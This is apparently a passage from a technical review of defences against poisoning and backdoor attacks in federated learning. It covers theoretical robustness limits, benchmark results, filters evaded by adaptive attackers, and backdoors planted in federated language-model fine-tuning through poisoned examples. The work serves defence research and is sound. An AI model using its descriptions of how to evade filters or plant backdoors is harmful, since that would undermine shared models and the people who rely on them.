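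Taik and colleagues suggest asking whether excluding an honest client would do more harm than missing an attacker. The answer depends on the application. A missed backdoor in a medical model could endanger many patients. Rejecting one of a hundred similar phones for a single round does little harm, but if only one clinic has data on a certain disease and the filter rejects it every round, the model could be useless for that clinic's patients.

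### Results for each client and class

An average false positive rate does not show which honest clients a filter rejects. FedSurrogate's rate of 9.1% among 16 honest clients could mean that each client was rejected in about nine of the 100 rounds, or that one was rejected in every round and another in almost half. Reporting each client's rejection rate would distinguish these cases, especially in runs without attackers, when every rejection is a mistake.

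Accuracy for each class would reveal the loss in the clinic example, and accuracy for each client, which few papers report, would show which institutions the loss affects. *FUSE* (2026) reports more targeted experiments, which test whether a filter that uses 20 trusted examples per class keeps the honest clients on whose data the model has the highest loss.

Researchers can also measure what a client's data contribute by training the model once with the client and once without it. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) similarly considers small groups of hospitals in which a major hospital turns malicious, and separates the accuracy lost to the attack from the accuracy lost because that hospital's honest data are gone. It also notes that if robust rules weight hospitals by the amount of data they hold, robustness depends on the attackers' share of the data, not on how many hospitals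 they control. Under such weighting, the three clinics would have less than 3% of the total influence.

Group results can also expose attacks like those described in *Fairis* (2026), which make a model less fair to particular groups while keeping its accuracy close to normal. The attackers' updates can look like honest ones in both size and effect on predictions, so a filter based on distance may miss them.

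These results are hard to collect because the server often does not know which groups a client's data represent. It would also have to trust the results that clients report about their own data.

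## Is there a limit to how well any filter can do?

A server that sees only updates cannot tell honest clients with unusual data from attackers that send the same updates, so every filter makes a mistake in one case or the other. Wrongly excluding nine of 30 honest clients can cause a squared error of up to 43% of the variance among clients. Adding clients does not lower this figure if the filter still excludes the same share. To do better, the server needs other information, such as trusted examples.

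### The same updates in two worlds

Suppose 30 clients each send a value for one parameter, and 21 send 0 while nine send 1. If everyone is honest and the nine have unusual data, the right answer is the average of all 30 values, 0.3. If the nine are attackers, the right answer is 0. The server receives the same 30 numbers in both cases, so any rule that uses only those numbers gives the same answer in both.

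A filter is off by 0.3 if it excludes the nine clients when they are honest or keeps them when they are attackers. The answer with the smallest worst-case error is 0.15, which is off by 0.15 in either case. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the errors in the two cases add up to at least 0.3 for any answer.

Better features cannot solve this problem, because the server calculates them from the same updates. But the argument works only if both worlds are plausible. A backdoor requires particular changes to the model, and the server can safely reject updates that make those changes if no honest client would send them. The problem is worst when honest clients' data vary so much that almost any update might come from one of them.

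### The cost of excluding honest clients

Suppose all $n$ clients are honest and a filter excludes $m$ of them. Let $a$ be the average update of the clients it keeps and $b$ the average of those it excludes. The exclusion moves the result by

$$a - \frac{(n-m)\,a + m\,b}{n} = \frac{m}{n}\,(a - b),$$

which is the share of clients excluded times the gap between the two groups.

To compare this error with how much clients differ, let $V$ be the variance among all $n$ clients, meaning their average squared distance from the overall average. Some of $V$ comes from differences within each group. The gap between the groups contributes the rest, which is $\frac{m(n-m)}{n^2}\lVert a-b\rVert^2$. $V$ is at least as large as this, so

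$$\text{squared error} = \frac{m^2}{n^2}\,\lVert a-b\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{m}{n-m}\,V.$$

For $n = 30$ and $m = 9$, the limit is $9/21 \approx 0.43$ times the variance, so the error itself is about 0.65 standard deviations.

The error reaches this limit only if all clients within each group send the same vector. They do in the example of 21 zeros and nine ones, where $V$ is 0.21 and the squared error is 0.09, and in the simplified example of seven hospitals and three clinics, where the limit is $3/7$. Real clients also differ within groups, so the error from excluding them is usually below the limit.

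It also matters which clients the filter excludes. If it picked $m$ honest clients at random, the expected squared error would be only

$$\frac{m}{(n-1)(n-m)}\,V,$$

which is about $0.015\,V$ in the example, or 29 times less than the limit. The same false positive rate of 30% can therefore do very little harm or a lot. A filter that removes the clients furthest from the average will tend to do more harm than random exclusion, unless those clients lie on opposite sides and cancel out.

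### A formal definition of robustness

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, proposed a definition that many later papers use. For $f < n/2$, an aggregation rule $F$ is $(f, \kappa)$-robust if, for any updates $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and every set $S$ of $n - f$ clients,

$$\lVert F(x_1, \dots, x_n) - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{\kappa}{n-f} \sum_{i \in S} \lVert x_i - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2,$$

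where $\bar{x}_S$ is the average of the updates in $S$. If $S$ is the honest group, the squared error is at most $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest updates. The server does not know which clients are honest, so the inequality has to hold for every group that might be.

If all the clients in $S$ agree, the right-hand side is zero and the rule must return exactly what they sent. With 21 zeros and nine ones, any rule robust to nine attackers must therefore return 0. The table shows how good that answer is in three worlds where the server receives the same 30 values.

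| Malicious clients | Right answer | Squared error | Variance of honest updates | Error divided by variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nine that send 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not defined |
| None | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Nine of those that send 0 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.75 |

In the last row, the attackers copy the majority, which makes an honest minority look smaller than it is. The ratio in that row is $f/(n-2f)$, and Allouah, Gupta and colleagues show that no rule can have a smaller $\kappa$. This limit depends only on the share of attackers, so it is the same for 900 attackers among 3,000 clients. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) notes the same weakness in an earlier definition, under which some error remains even with infinitely many clients.

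Multi-Krum does worse than this limit. Bareilles and colleagues prove that its $\kappa$ is at least $4f/(n-2f)$ when it keeps $n - f$ clients and $n > 3f$. With nine attackers among 30 clients, by their formulas, it is between 3 and 7.8. The factor of 4 appears because attackers can pull the result past the majority to the other side, which doubles the error and so makes the squared error four times as large.

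A filter can get closer to the limit by looking for the $n - f$ updates that cluster most tightly around one centre and treating the rest as outliers. *Near-Optimal Resilient Aggregation Rules for Distributed Learning Using 1-Center and 1-Mean Clustering* (2023) proves that even an approximate solution to this problem gives near-optimal robustness.

"Near-optimal" usually allows for a constant factor, which can be large. *Fixing by Mixing* describes nearest neighbour mixing, in which the server replaces each update with the average of its $n - f$ nearest neighbours before applying another rule. The proven $\kappa$ for Krum with mixing is up to 56 times the limit. With nine attackers among 30 clients, this guarantee is weaker than the one for Krum alone, although the true error may be much smaller.

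### The price when nobody attacks

Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, studied what robust rules cost when every client is honest. They proved that if a rule is $(f, \kappa)$-robust, its squared error can be as high as

$$\frac{f}{n-f}$$

times the variance among all $n$ clients, or higher. This is also the most that wrongly excluding $f$ honest clients can cost. The worst case therefore gets worse as the rule tolerates more attackers, even if none ever appear.

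*Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) gives a short proof that extends the example of 21 zeros and nine ones to any $n$ and $f$.

The trimmed mean matches the limit exactly. With 30 clients and nine values trimmed off each end for each parameter, its worst-case error is 0.43 times the variance. Dropping all 18 values from one end could produce an error of up to $18/12 = 1.5$ times the variance, but trimming both ends equally keeps the error down. The worst-case error is 0.88 times the variance for the median and equal to the variance for the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

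The theorem concerns the worst possible set of updates, so a robust rule may lose no accuracy on other sets. For example, the trimmed mean loses none if honest values are spread symmetrically around their average. Yang and colleagues also prove limits for training, assuming that clients use all their data at each step, send an update after every step and have gradients whose variance stays below a fixed level.

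### Errors that more training cannot remove

When clients' data differ, a robust rule can push the model in a slightly wrong direction every round. In *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025) separate the error that disappears with enough training from a "Byzantine error" that does not. They assume that the variance among honest clients' gradients is at most $G^2$, and construct two training problems with different best models and a robust rule that returns the same result for both. Training can therefore reach the best model on at most one of them. On the other, the squared length of the average honest gradient, which would be zero at the best model, stays at roughly $\kappa G^2$ or more.

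A fixed limit on the variance is unrealistic even for simple problems. If one client's loss is $\theta^2/2$ and another's is zero for every $\theta$, their gradients are $\theta$ and 0. The variance is then $\theta^2/4$, which has no upper limit. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, therefore let the variance grow to $G^2 + B^2 \lVert \nabla L \rVert^2$, where $\nabla L$ is the average honest gradient. The remaining error is then of the order of

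$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{1 - \kappa B^2}.$$

With $\kappa = 0.75$, this is $0.75\,G^2$ if $B = 0$ and $3\,G^2$ if $B = 1$.

Both papers prove their limits for the worst rule with a given $\kappa$, so a particular filter might do better. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, proved a limit for every training method, including filters. Their proof applies the two-worlds argument to the whole of training. One group of $f$ clients has data that favour one model, and the rest have data that favour another. Either that group or an equally large group among the others may be malicious, but the malicious clients follow the normal procedure throughout, so the server sees the same updates in every round. Whatever model it ends up with has a substantial error in at least one of the two cases. For the squared gradient, the limit is

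$$\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\cdot G^2.$$

With nine attackers among 30 clients, this comes to $0.19\,G^2$ if $B = 0$ and $0.75\,G^2$ if $B = 1$. Once the share of attackers reaches $1/(2+B^2)$, no method can guarantee any level of accuracy. If $B = 1$, more than two thirds of the clients must therefore be honest, rather than a simple majority.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues saw a similar failure on MNIST when each client held images of only one digit. Krum, the trimmed mean, the median and the geometric median, all with nearest neighbour mixing, stopped working once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious. A limit of a quarter would correspond to $B^2 = 2$. The result fits the theorem, but four rules failing does not show that every other method would fail at the same point.

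### Guessing the number of attackers

A server that uses Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean has to choose how many attackers to guard against, $\hat{f}$, without knowing the true number, $f$. Chen and colleagues show that the error can be unlimited if $\hat{f}$ is less than $f$. For example, if the server trims eight values off each end and nine of 30 clients send the same huge number, one of the huge numbers remains among the 14 values that the server averages.

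Guessing too high has a limited cost. For every rule that is robust to $\hat{f} \ge f$ attackers, Chen and colleagues prove that the worst-case squared error is at least

$$\frac{\hat{f}}{n - f - \hat{f}}$$

times the variance of the honest updates. With 30 clients and nine attackers, this is 0.75 if the server guesses correctly and 2 if it guards against 14. They also prove that Krum with nearest neighbour mixing stays within 84 times the limit, so the formula describes how the best achievable error grows better than it predicts its size.

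They tested the trade-off by training an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients and the trimmed mean. The attackers sent large random numbers. The table shows accuracy when the clients' data is very different ($\alpha = 0.1$) and when it is similar ($\alpha = 10$).

| Values trimmed off each end | No attackers, $\alpha = 0.1$ | No attackers, $\alpha = 10$ | Four attackers, $\alpha = 0.1$ | Four attackers, $\alpha = 10$ |
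|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

With four attackers, trimming three values from each end instead of four nearly ruins the model. The attackers' values are equally likely to be positive or negative, so all four have the same sign for about one parameter in eight, and one of them remains after trimming.

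When no attackers are present, guarding against four lowers accuracy by only about two percentage points if clients' data are similar, but by 17 points if the data are very different. For a server that must trim either four values or none, these figures imply that trimming gives higher expected accuracy when the chance of a four-attacker attack is above 3% with similar data, or above 28% with very different data.

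When clients had very different data and the server trimmed four values, accuracy was higher with four attackers than with none. The worst-case formula predicts the opposite, but the attackers sent random numbers, which are far from the worst case. Random numbers tend to land at the extremes, where the server trims them instead of honest clients' values.

### Which limits apply to filters?

Some of these results cover any filter, while others cover only rules that meet the formal definition of robustness.

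| Result | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Two-worlds argument | Every rule that uses only the updates |
| Cost of $m/(n-m)$ | Every filter that averages the clients it keeps, when all are honest |
| Limits on $\kappa$ and on accuracy without an attack (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, Chen and colleagues) | Every rule that meets the definition, including Multi-Krum |
| Training limits that depend on $\kappa$ (Shi and colleagues, Ruan and colleagues) | The worst rule with a given $\kappa$ |
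| Training limit for any method (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues) | All methods without trusted data, including filters |

AUROR does not meet the definition. Suppose 21 clients send 0 and nine send 0.01, and AUROR requires a gap of $\alpha = 0.02$ between groups. AUROR then excludes nobody, so the average is 0.003, but the definition requires exactly 0. FoolsGold does not meet it either, because it gives no weight to honest clients that send identical updates, nor does FLAME, because it adds noise even when all honest clients agree.

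AUROR's threshold therefore avoids the drawback that Yang and colleagues describe, as long as honest groups are no more than 0.02 apart. But nine attackers can also stay within that distance and move the parameter by up to 0.006. If honest groups are further apart, AUROR excludes the honest minority just as it would exclude attackers.

The definition also lets attackers send any update, whereas Shen and colleagues designed AUROR for attackers that can change only their training data. Against these weaker attackers, plain averaging can be more accurate than a robust rule if few clients are poisoned and honest clients' data vary a lot. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) proves that the lasting error with plain averaging is at most of the order of $\delta^2 A^2$, where $\delta$ is the share of poisoned clients and $A$ limits how far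 false labels can shift their gradients. With a robust rule, the corresponding bound grows with the differences between honest clients.

### Evidence from outside the round

The two-worlds argument does not hold if the server has evidence that would differ between the two worlds, and a client's history can provide such evidence. Honest clients usually calculate gradients on small random batches of their data, so their updates vary by chance. This variation averages out over many rounds, but a bias that an attacker adds every round does not.

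Ruan and colleagues analyse this effect when clients use momentum, meaning that each sends a running average of its gradients. Without momentum, random batches add a lasting error of order at most $\kappa\sigma^2/(1-\kappa B^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance they cause. Momentum removes this error but not the one caused by differences in clients' data. In their MNIST experiments with 17 honest clients, robust rules with momentum did about as well as plain averaging when clients had similar data and used one image at a time. When clients had very different data, the robust rules did worse with or without momentum.

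Checking a client's history cannot remove that gap because a clinic's unusual data are just as unusual in round 100 as in round 1. Any check based on history, including FLDetector, can also miss attackers that use the same false labels in every round.

With trusted examples, the server can tell the two worlds apart even if attackers are consistent. If the examples represent all honest clients, the server's own value for the parameter in the first example would be about 0.3 when the nine clients are honest and about 0 when they are attackers. Ruan and colleagues exclude methods that score clients' trustworthiness from their analysis because these typically need clean data on the server. Like FLTrust, such methods can work without an honest majority. *The search for an antidote to Byzantine attacks*, an article from the Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI, reports that one of them, Bant, scored 0.956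 out of 1 when 60% of clients flipped labels, while an older method, Zeno, scored 0.014.

However, a random sample may miss the kind of data in dispute. In the clinic example, about 2% of all scans show the rare disease, so 100 trusted scans drawn at random would have a 13% chance of including none that show it. The server then could not distinguish the clinics from attackers inventing the disease.

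## How well do the filters do in independent tests?

Independent tests show that filters can stop most attacks when clients have similar data. When the data differ, many filters do poorly, and some do worse than plain averaging. In the largest benchmark, attacks using false training data on handwritten digits succeeded against AUROR 13% of the time with IID data and 68% of the time with non-IID data. In other tests, attackers who knew how a filter worked could often get past it, and excluding whole clients failed when most clients unknowingly held some poisoned data.

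### The FLPoison benchmark

Designers of a new filter usually choose the attacks, data and rival methods for its tests. To compare defences on equal terms, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called FLPoison and ran 15 attacks against 17 defences and the plain average. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with IID and non-IID data, and two training algorithms. Clients send an update after one round of local training under FedSGD and after five under FedOpt. Excluding the plain average, this gives 2,040 combinations.

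Eight of the attacks falsify updates to lower the model's accuracy. The other seven use false training data to make the model give particular wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues classify all seven as data poisoning, although some also alter the resulting update.

Their settings indicate that 24 of 50 clients were malicious in the MNIST tests and four of 20 in the CIFAR-10 tests. The MNIST tests are therefore much harder for a filter, even though the images are simpler. The limit $f/(n-2f)$ from Allouah, Gupta and colleagues means that no robust rule can guarantee a squared error below 12 times the variance of honest updates on MNIST, or below a third of the variance on CIFAR-10. Krum and Multi-Krum also require $2f + 2 < n$, and the MNIST tests narrowly fail this condition because both sides equal 50.

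### Results against false training data

The table shows the attack success rate in percent, averaged over the seven data poisoning attacks, so lower is better. Each cell gives the result under FedSGD, then under FedOpt.

| Rule | MNIST, IID | MNIST, non-IID | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 77.7 / 90.9 | 62.5 / 75.7 | 72.2 / 41.6 | 62.0 / 55.8 |
| AUROR | 13.4 / 19.1 | 67.7 / 68.4 | 8.7 / 17.9 | 22.8 / 56.7 |
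| Multi-Krum | 11.8 / 19.0 | 44.4 / 54.6 | 9.1 / 8.3 | 8.8 / 8.2 |
| FLAME | 11.8 / 6.3 | 30.3 / 40.3 | 12.3 / 21.4 | 17.7 / 20.3 |
| DnC | 38.9 / 58.5 | 59.6 / 55.7 | 16.6 / 9.8 | 26.4 / 17.7 |
| FLTrust | 20.1 / 21.0 | 20.4 / 13.8 | 48.5 / 45.7 | 45.9 / 45.1 |

With IID data, AUROR did about as well as Multi-Krum and FLAME, a good result for the oldest filter in the table. However, Zhang and colleagues tested their own version of AUROR, which makes a new filtering decision in every round.

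AUROR did much worse on non-IID data. Under FedSGD on MNIST, the attack's success rate rose from 13.4% to 67.7%, higher than the 62.5% for plain averaging. AUROR was also slightly worse than plain averaging on non-IID CIFAR-10 under FedOpt. With non-IID data, the two groups AUROR finds may reflect differences in honest clients' label mixes rather than the attack.

FLTrust was the best of these rules on non-IID MNIST but let almost half of the attacks succeed on CIFAR-10. Its trusted examples are clean, so they may reveal little about a backdoor that activates only when a trigger is present.

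These averages can hide a serious weakness. An average of 13.4% over seven attacks could mean that one attack succeeds 94% of the time and the others never do. The seven attacks also differed in strength. On CIFAR-10, averaged over all defences, a simple backdoor called BadNets succeeded 74% of the time, while an attack that alternates between doing damage and hiding it succeeded 5% of the time.

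### Results against falsified updates

The next table shows the model's average accuracy, in percent, for the eight model poisoning attacks. Higher is better, and each cell again gives FedSGD first and FedOpt second.

| Rule | MNIST, IID | MNIST, non-IID | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 71.2 / 75.1 | 47.0 / 56.5 | 57.4 / 63.5 | 51.1 / 56.8 |
| AUROR | 85.6 / 88.2 | 50.8 / 70.5 | 65.9 / 67.5 | 28.7 / 61.2 |
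| Multi-Krum | 70.3 / 65.5 | 46.0 / 47.0 | 67.1 / 73.6 | 46.0 / 71.5 |
| FLAME | 94.4 / 85.9 | 55.0 / 70.9 | 74.6 / 75.3 | 51.7 / 68.0 |
| DnC | 95.1 / 97.6 | 66.1 / 74.5 | 75.2 / 76.5 | 52.3 / 75.4 |
| FLTrust | 95.4 / 93.3 | 88.3 / 90.8 | 75.4 / 72.7 | 69.3 / 70.8 |

Shen and colleagues did not design AUROR for falsified updates, yet it beat plain averaging in seven of the eight settings. The exception was non-IID CIFAR-10 under FedSGD, where accuracy was 28.7% with AUROR and 51.1% with plain averaging. AUROR may have done worse there because it rejected honest clients and kept attackers. Four attackers among 20 clients have 20% of the weight in a plain average, but a third if a filter rejects eight honest clients and no attackers. Zhang and colleagues do not report which clients the filters rejected, so their results cannot confirm this explanation.

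In the same setting, several defences that exclude no clients did better than every filter. Clipping reached 63.5%, the geometric median 63.4% and the coordinate-wise median 61.0%, while the best filter, DnC, reached 52.3%.

FLTrust had the highest average accuracy on both data sets, but its trusted examples followed the same distribution as the clients' data, and a real server may not be able to get such examples. Zhang and colleagues recommend FLAME where model poisoning is a concern, although FLTrust and DnC had higher average accuracy on both data sets.

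The study also varied the number of attackers among 50 clients on MNIST, using three strong model poisoning attacks. When the number rose from five to 24, accuracy fell by about 35% with Krum and 20% with FLAME, but only about 1% with DnC and FLTrust.

### Accuracy and running time

The benchmark contains no false positive rates, and its tables give accuracy without an attack only as an average over all defences. The data poisoning tests still give some idea of how much filtering reduces accuracy. Under FedSGD on MNIST, these attacks hardly affected the accuracy of plain averaging, so a filter that scored lower probably did so because it discarded honest updates.

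With IID data, plain averaging reached 95.2% accuracy, Multi-Krum 96.4%, FLAME 97.0% and DnC 93.6%, so these three filters lowered accuracy little or not at all. AUROR reached only 84.7%. With non-IID data, plain averaging reached 94.7%, but FLAME reached only 88.5%, Multi-Krum 81.6% and DnC 75.2%. AUROR nearly matched plain averaging in both accuracy (94.6%) and attack success rate, so it may have changed the average very little.

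These comparisons are rough because strict filtering slowed training on non-IID data so much that some defences needed a lower learning rate. FoolsGold did not run properly on CIFAR-10, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to settings that do not adapt to the data.

Running times varied even more than accuracy. On MNIST, AUROR took 194 times as long as plain averaging, DnC 735 times and FoolsGold 1,634 times. Most rules that use robust statistics, including Krum and the median, took 15 to 53 times as long. Averaging is very fast, so even AUROR's running time may be short compared with the clients' own training. Zhang and colleagues report that DeepSight took 1,710,000 times as long as averaging. If averaging took a thousandth of a second, DeepSight would need almost half an hour per round, so the figure may be a misprint.

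### How 50 papers tested their defences

The benchmark results help explain why a filter can do very well in its designers' tests but worse in independent ones. Khan and colleagues reviewed the experiments in 50 papers on defences and found that many used conditions that make defence easier.

| Choice | Share of the 50 papers |
|---|---|
| IID client data | about 50% |
| Simple attacks, such as random noise or label flipping | about 40% |
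| FedSGD, which trains more slowly than newer methods | about 40% |
| A system with thousands of devices or more | 24% |
| Separate results for each client | 4% |

They also state that about 30% of the papers used only MNIST, but in their own list, about six papers (12%) did. The 30% may instead be MNIST's share of all the data sets that the papers used.

How well a filter does depends heavily on the dataset. When Khan and colleagues tested the trimmed mean with 20% of clients malicious, accuracy fell by less than 1% on MNIST but by as much as 50% on CIFAR-10.

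The training algorithm can have a similar effect. In an earlier study of MNIST, an attack lowered accuracy from 96% to 81% over 2,000 rounds of FedSGD. Khan and colleagues switched to FedAvg, in which clients do more training between rounds, and reached 98% accuracy in 50 rounds. The same attack then lowered it only to 96%. They explain that faster training gives attackers less time to do damage. Improving the training might therefore help more than adding a filter.

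They also showed that a single accuracy figure can hide damage to rare classes. They removed 90% of the CIFAR-10 images from every class except one and trained a model with the trimmed mean. An attack lowered overall accuracy from 68% to 48%, a loss of less than a third, but it lowered average accuracy across the ten classes from 52% to 27%, a loss of almost half. The difference arose because accuracy held up better on the common class than on the rare ones.

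### FLDetector tested again

Khan and colleagues repeated tests of FLDetector, which predicts each client's next update from its past ones. They added slight noise to the images or the labels to make the task harder. On MNIST and a set of clothing images, FLDetector caught every attacker and excluded no honest clients. On FEMNIST, in which each client holds one person's handwriting, it flagged no clients, so it missed every attacker. The results were the same with both kinds of noise and with both FedSGD and FedAvg.

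The suspicion scores on FEMNIST may have overlapped too much to form separate groups, which Khan and colleagues attribute to the variety of handwriting. FLDetector's designers got better results on FEMNIST, so the added noise or other differences in the set-up may also have contributed, though the same kinds of noise did no harm on the other two data sets.

Detection errors can also undermine model repair. FedRecover reconstructs a poisoned model from stored updates after a filter has identified the attackers. On FEMNIST, an attack reduced accuracy from 82% to 66%, and FedRecover raised it to 74%. When the filter missed 30% of attackers and excluded 30% of honest clients, FedRecover reached only 67%, one percentage point above the unrepaired model. Saving every update for this kind of repair took about 200 GB in a 1,000-round test on MNIST.

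### Attackers who know the filter

An adaptive attacker only has to keep its updates within the range that the filter accepts, and that range has to allow some variation because honest clients differ.

Suppose that honest values for one parameter follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the server rejects any value more than $2\sigma$ from the average. The server then rejects about 5% of honest clients. Differences among honest clients mostly cancel out, but colluding attackers can all push the average in the same direction. If 20% of the clients push by almost $2\sigma$, the average moves by up to $0.4\sigma$ in every round.

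How much room this leaves depends on the data:

$$\sigma^2 = \sigma_{\text{chance}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{data}}^2.$$

The first part comes from the random choice of examples and shrinks as clients use more of them. The second part comes from lasting differences between clients' data, so it is zero when the data are IID, and using more examples does not remove it.

If non-IID data double $\sigma$, the server can double its limit, but this also doubles how far a malicious update can deviate and still be accepted. If the server keeps the old limit, which is now only one standard deviation, it rejects about 32% of honest clients.

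The FLPoison results show this effect. The next table gives accuracy in percent on MNIST under FedSGD, averaged over all defences. The last three attacks listed keep false updates close to honest ones.

| Attack | IID data | Non-IID data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9 | 93.7 |
| Random noise | 58.0 | 66.2 |
| A little is enough | 88.7 | 31.6 |
| MinMax | 87.2 | 27.6 |
| MinSum | 87.9 | 26.0 |

The three attacks that disguise malicious updates as honest ones did little harm with IID data but ruined the model with non-IID data. Random noise, which isn't disguised, gained no such advantage from non-IID data. The effect of non-IID data was weaker on CIFAR-10, where a smaller share of clients was malicious. There, MinMax lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 67.1% with IID data and from 63.0% to 49.9% with non-IID data.

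An attacker can also design its updates to evade a specific filter. Khan and colleagues targeted FLDetector by keeping malicious updates close to what the filter predicted. They tried four data sets, two training algorithms and four proportions of malicious clients. At least some attackers escaped detection in 30 of the 32 combinations.

The attack also caused FLDetector to exclude honest clients. On MNIST under FedSGD, with 20 malicious clients among 100, FLDetector missed every attacker and rejected 45% of the honest clients. That would leave 44 honest clients and 20 attackers, raising the attackers' share from 20% to 31%.

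Combining defences may help. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) reports tests with non-IID data in which an attacker with full knowledge defeated individual defences using between one and four malicious clients. Three combined defences withstood eight, but they were proposed in the same paper and still need independent tests. *BackFed* (2025), another benchmark, found hidden failures in leading defences, especially when client participation was realistic and attackers adapted their triggers. It confirmed that older methods are still sufficient under some conditions.

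### Poisoned examples among honest clients

Filters that exclude clients assume that an attack comes from a limited number of them. This assumption can fail when organisations fine-tune a language model together. They may all use conversations, crowdsourced answers or public data sets, and an outsider can plant poisoned examples in these sources. Many clients may follow the rules and still unknowingly train the model to respond to a trigger.

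Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, tested a backdoor attack with ten clients that trained 7-billion-parameter language models to answer questions. When 10% of each client's examples were poisoned, the backdoor worked in 93% to almost 100% of cases, with little effect on ordinary answers. When only 2% were poisoned, it still worked in more than 70% of cases.

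They describe the backdoor as a weak signal that grows clearer when the server combines updates. If client $i$'s update is $h_i + b$, where $b$ is the same push towards the backdoor for every client, the difference between two clients is

$$(h_i + b) - (h_j + b) = h_i - h_j.$$

A filter that only compares clients with each other cannot detect the backdoor, because it disappears in the comparison. The backdoor stays in the average whichever clients the server excludes.

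If only some clients hold poisoned examples, their updates differ from the rest. Krum and FreqFed kept the backdoor's success rate close to zero when fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data, but both failed once most clients did. A filter can therefore be useful even when no client is malicious.

Excluding them is still wasteful. If a tenth of a client's examples are poisoned, the server loses nine clean examples for every poisoned one. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProtegoFed*, therefore proposed removing individual examples before training begins:

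1. Each client calculates the gradient that every one of its examples produces, converts it to frequencies and clusters the examples.
2. The client sends the server only the centre of its largest cluster.
3. The server clusters these centres and sends the average of the main group back to all clients.
4. Each client clusters its examples again together with this shared centre and keeps only the examples in the same cluster as the centre.

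One study tested four kinds of backdoor on four sets of questions, with 25 clients and 10% of each client's data poisoned. The backdoor worked more than 90% of the time in 13 of the 16 tests with no defence, 13 with FreqFed and 12 with Krum. ProtegoFed reduced the success rate to zero in all 16 tests and found 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples.

ProtegoFed also has false positives, but each one removes a single example rather than a whole client. With a 1-billion-parameter model, it found 95% of the poisoned examples, but the reported scores imply that almost half of the examples it removed were clean, which would be about 9% of all clean examples. When no examples were poisoned, it lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

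ProtegoFed depends on clients to clean their own data, and malicious clients can refuse. When 40% of the clients refused and trained on poisoned data, the backdoor worked 40% of the time. Adding FreqFed reduced this to zero. The two methods address different problems, and a system exposed to both problems would need both kinds of defence. ProtegoFed also fails if poisoned examples of the same kind dominate on most clients, because the shared centre then represents the poisoned examples.

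Client-level filters for language models are still improving. *FedGraph* (2026) uses a changing graph to cluster clients during fine-tuning and reports that this stops backdoors from compromised clients without reducing performance on the main task. But a method that compares whole clients would probably have the same difficulty if most clients held the same poisoned data.

### Do very large systems need filters?

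Khan and colleagues' Stack Overflow test suggests that a very large system may need no filter against an ordinary untargeted attack. They found no damage at all when fewer than 2% of clients were malicious, and they describe plain averaging as unaffected below 5%, which would be about 15,000 devices.

Size alone does not guarantee this result. A 2022 study that two of the same researchers co-wrote found that malicious clients did some harm to plain averaging on three other data sets, even when they were only 0.01% of all clients. The difference could come from the data or the model as well as the number of clients.

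The Stack Overflow test also doesn't cover backdoors, which may need far fewer clients. The server picked 50 clients in each of 1,500 rounds, making 75,000 picks in total. If only 30 of the 300,000 devices were malicious, they would still be picked 7.5 times between them on average. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted a backdoor in a single round by greatly enlarging one update, so a few picks could be enough on an unprotected server. Clipping would limit the size of such an update with little downside, and would keep honest clients with unusual data in the average.

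Clipping is a weaker defence when attackers make up a large share of clients. In FLPoison's tests with FedSGD on IID MNIST, clipping left the average success rate of data poisoning unchanged at 78%. Multi-Krum and FLAME both reduced it to 12%.

### When is filtering worth its cost?

In the FLPoison tests with IID data on MNIST under FedSGD, FLAME made the model slightly more accurate than plain averaging did and stopped most attacks, so its main drawback was computing time. As a rough guide, these results give a group of hospitals with similar patients good reason to use a filter of this kind.

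With non-IID data, FLAME reduced the attack success rate by 32 percentage points but lowered accuracy by about six points. Suppose the loss of accuracy is the same without an attack, the chance of an attack is 10%, and 1% of inputs would carry the trigger. The filter then prevents an average of $0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.32 = 0.00032$ triggered errors per input and causes about 0.06 ordinary errors, so it is worth using only if a triggered error does at least 190 times as much harm as an ordinary one.

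That could be true of a medical or security system, but probably not of a keyboard that suggests the next word. The comparison also treats all ordinary errors alike. If most of them affect patients of one excluded clinic, the harm from a triggered error would have to be even greater to justify the filter.

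## Can a server screen updates it is not allowed to read?

A server can check that an update is not too large without reading it. It can also compare hidden updates with each other, as most filters require, but this takes far more computation or another party that clients have to trust. Many systems use secure aggregation to hide individual updates from the server because an update can reveal a client's training data.

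### How the masks cancel

Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues at Google note in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2017) that even when data stay on a phone, someone who inspects the user's latest update can sometimes learn individual words the user typed. The server needs only the sum of the updates to train the model, so they designed a protocol that reveals only that sum to the server.

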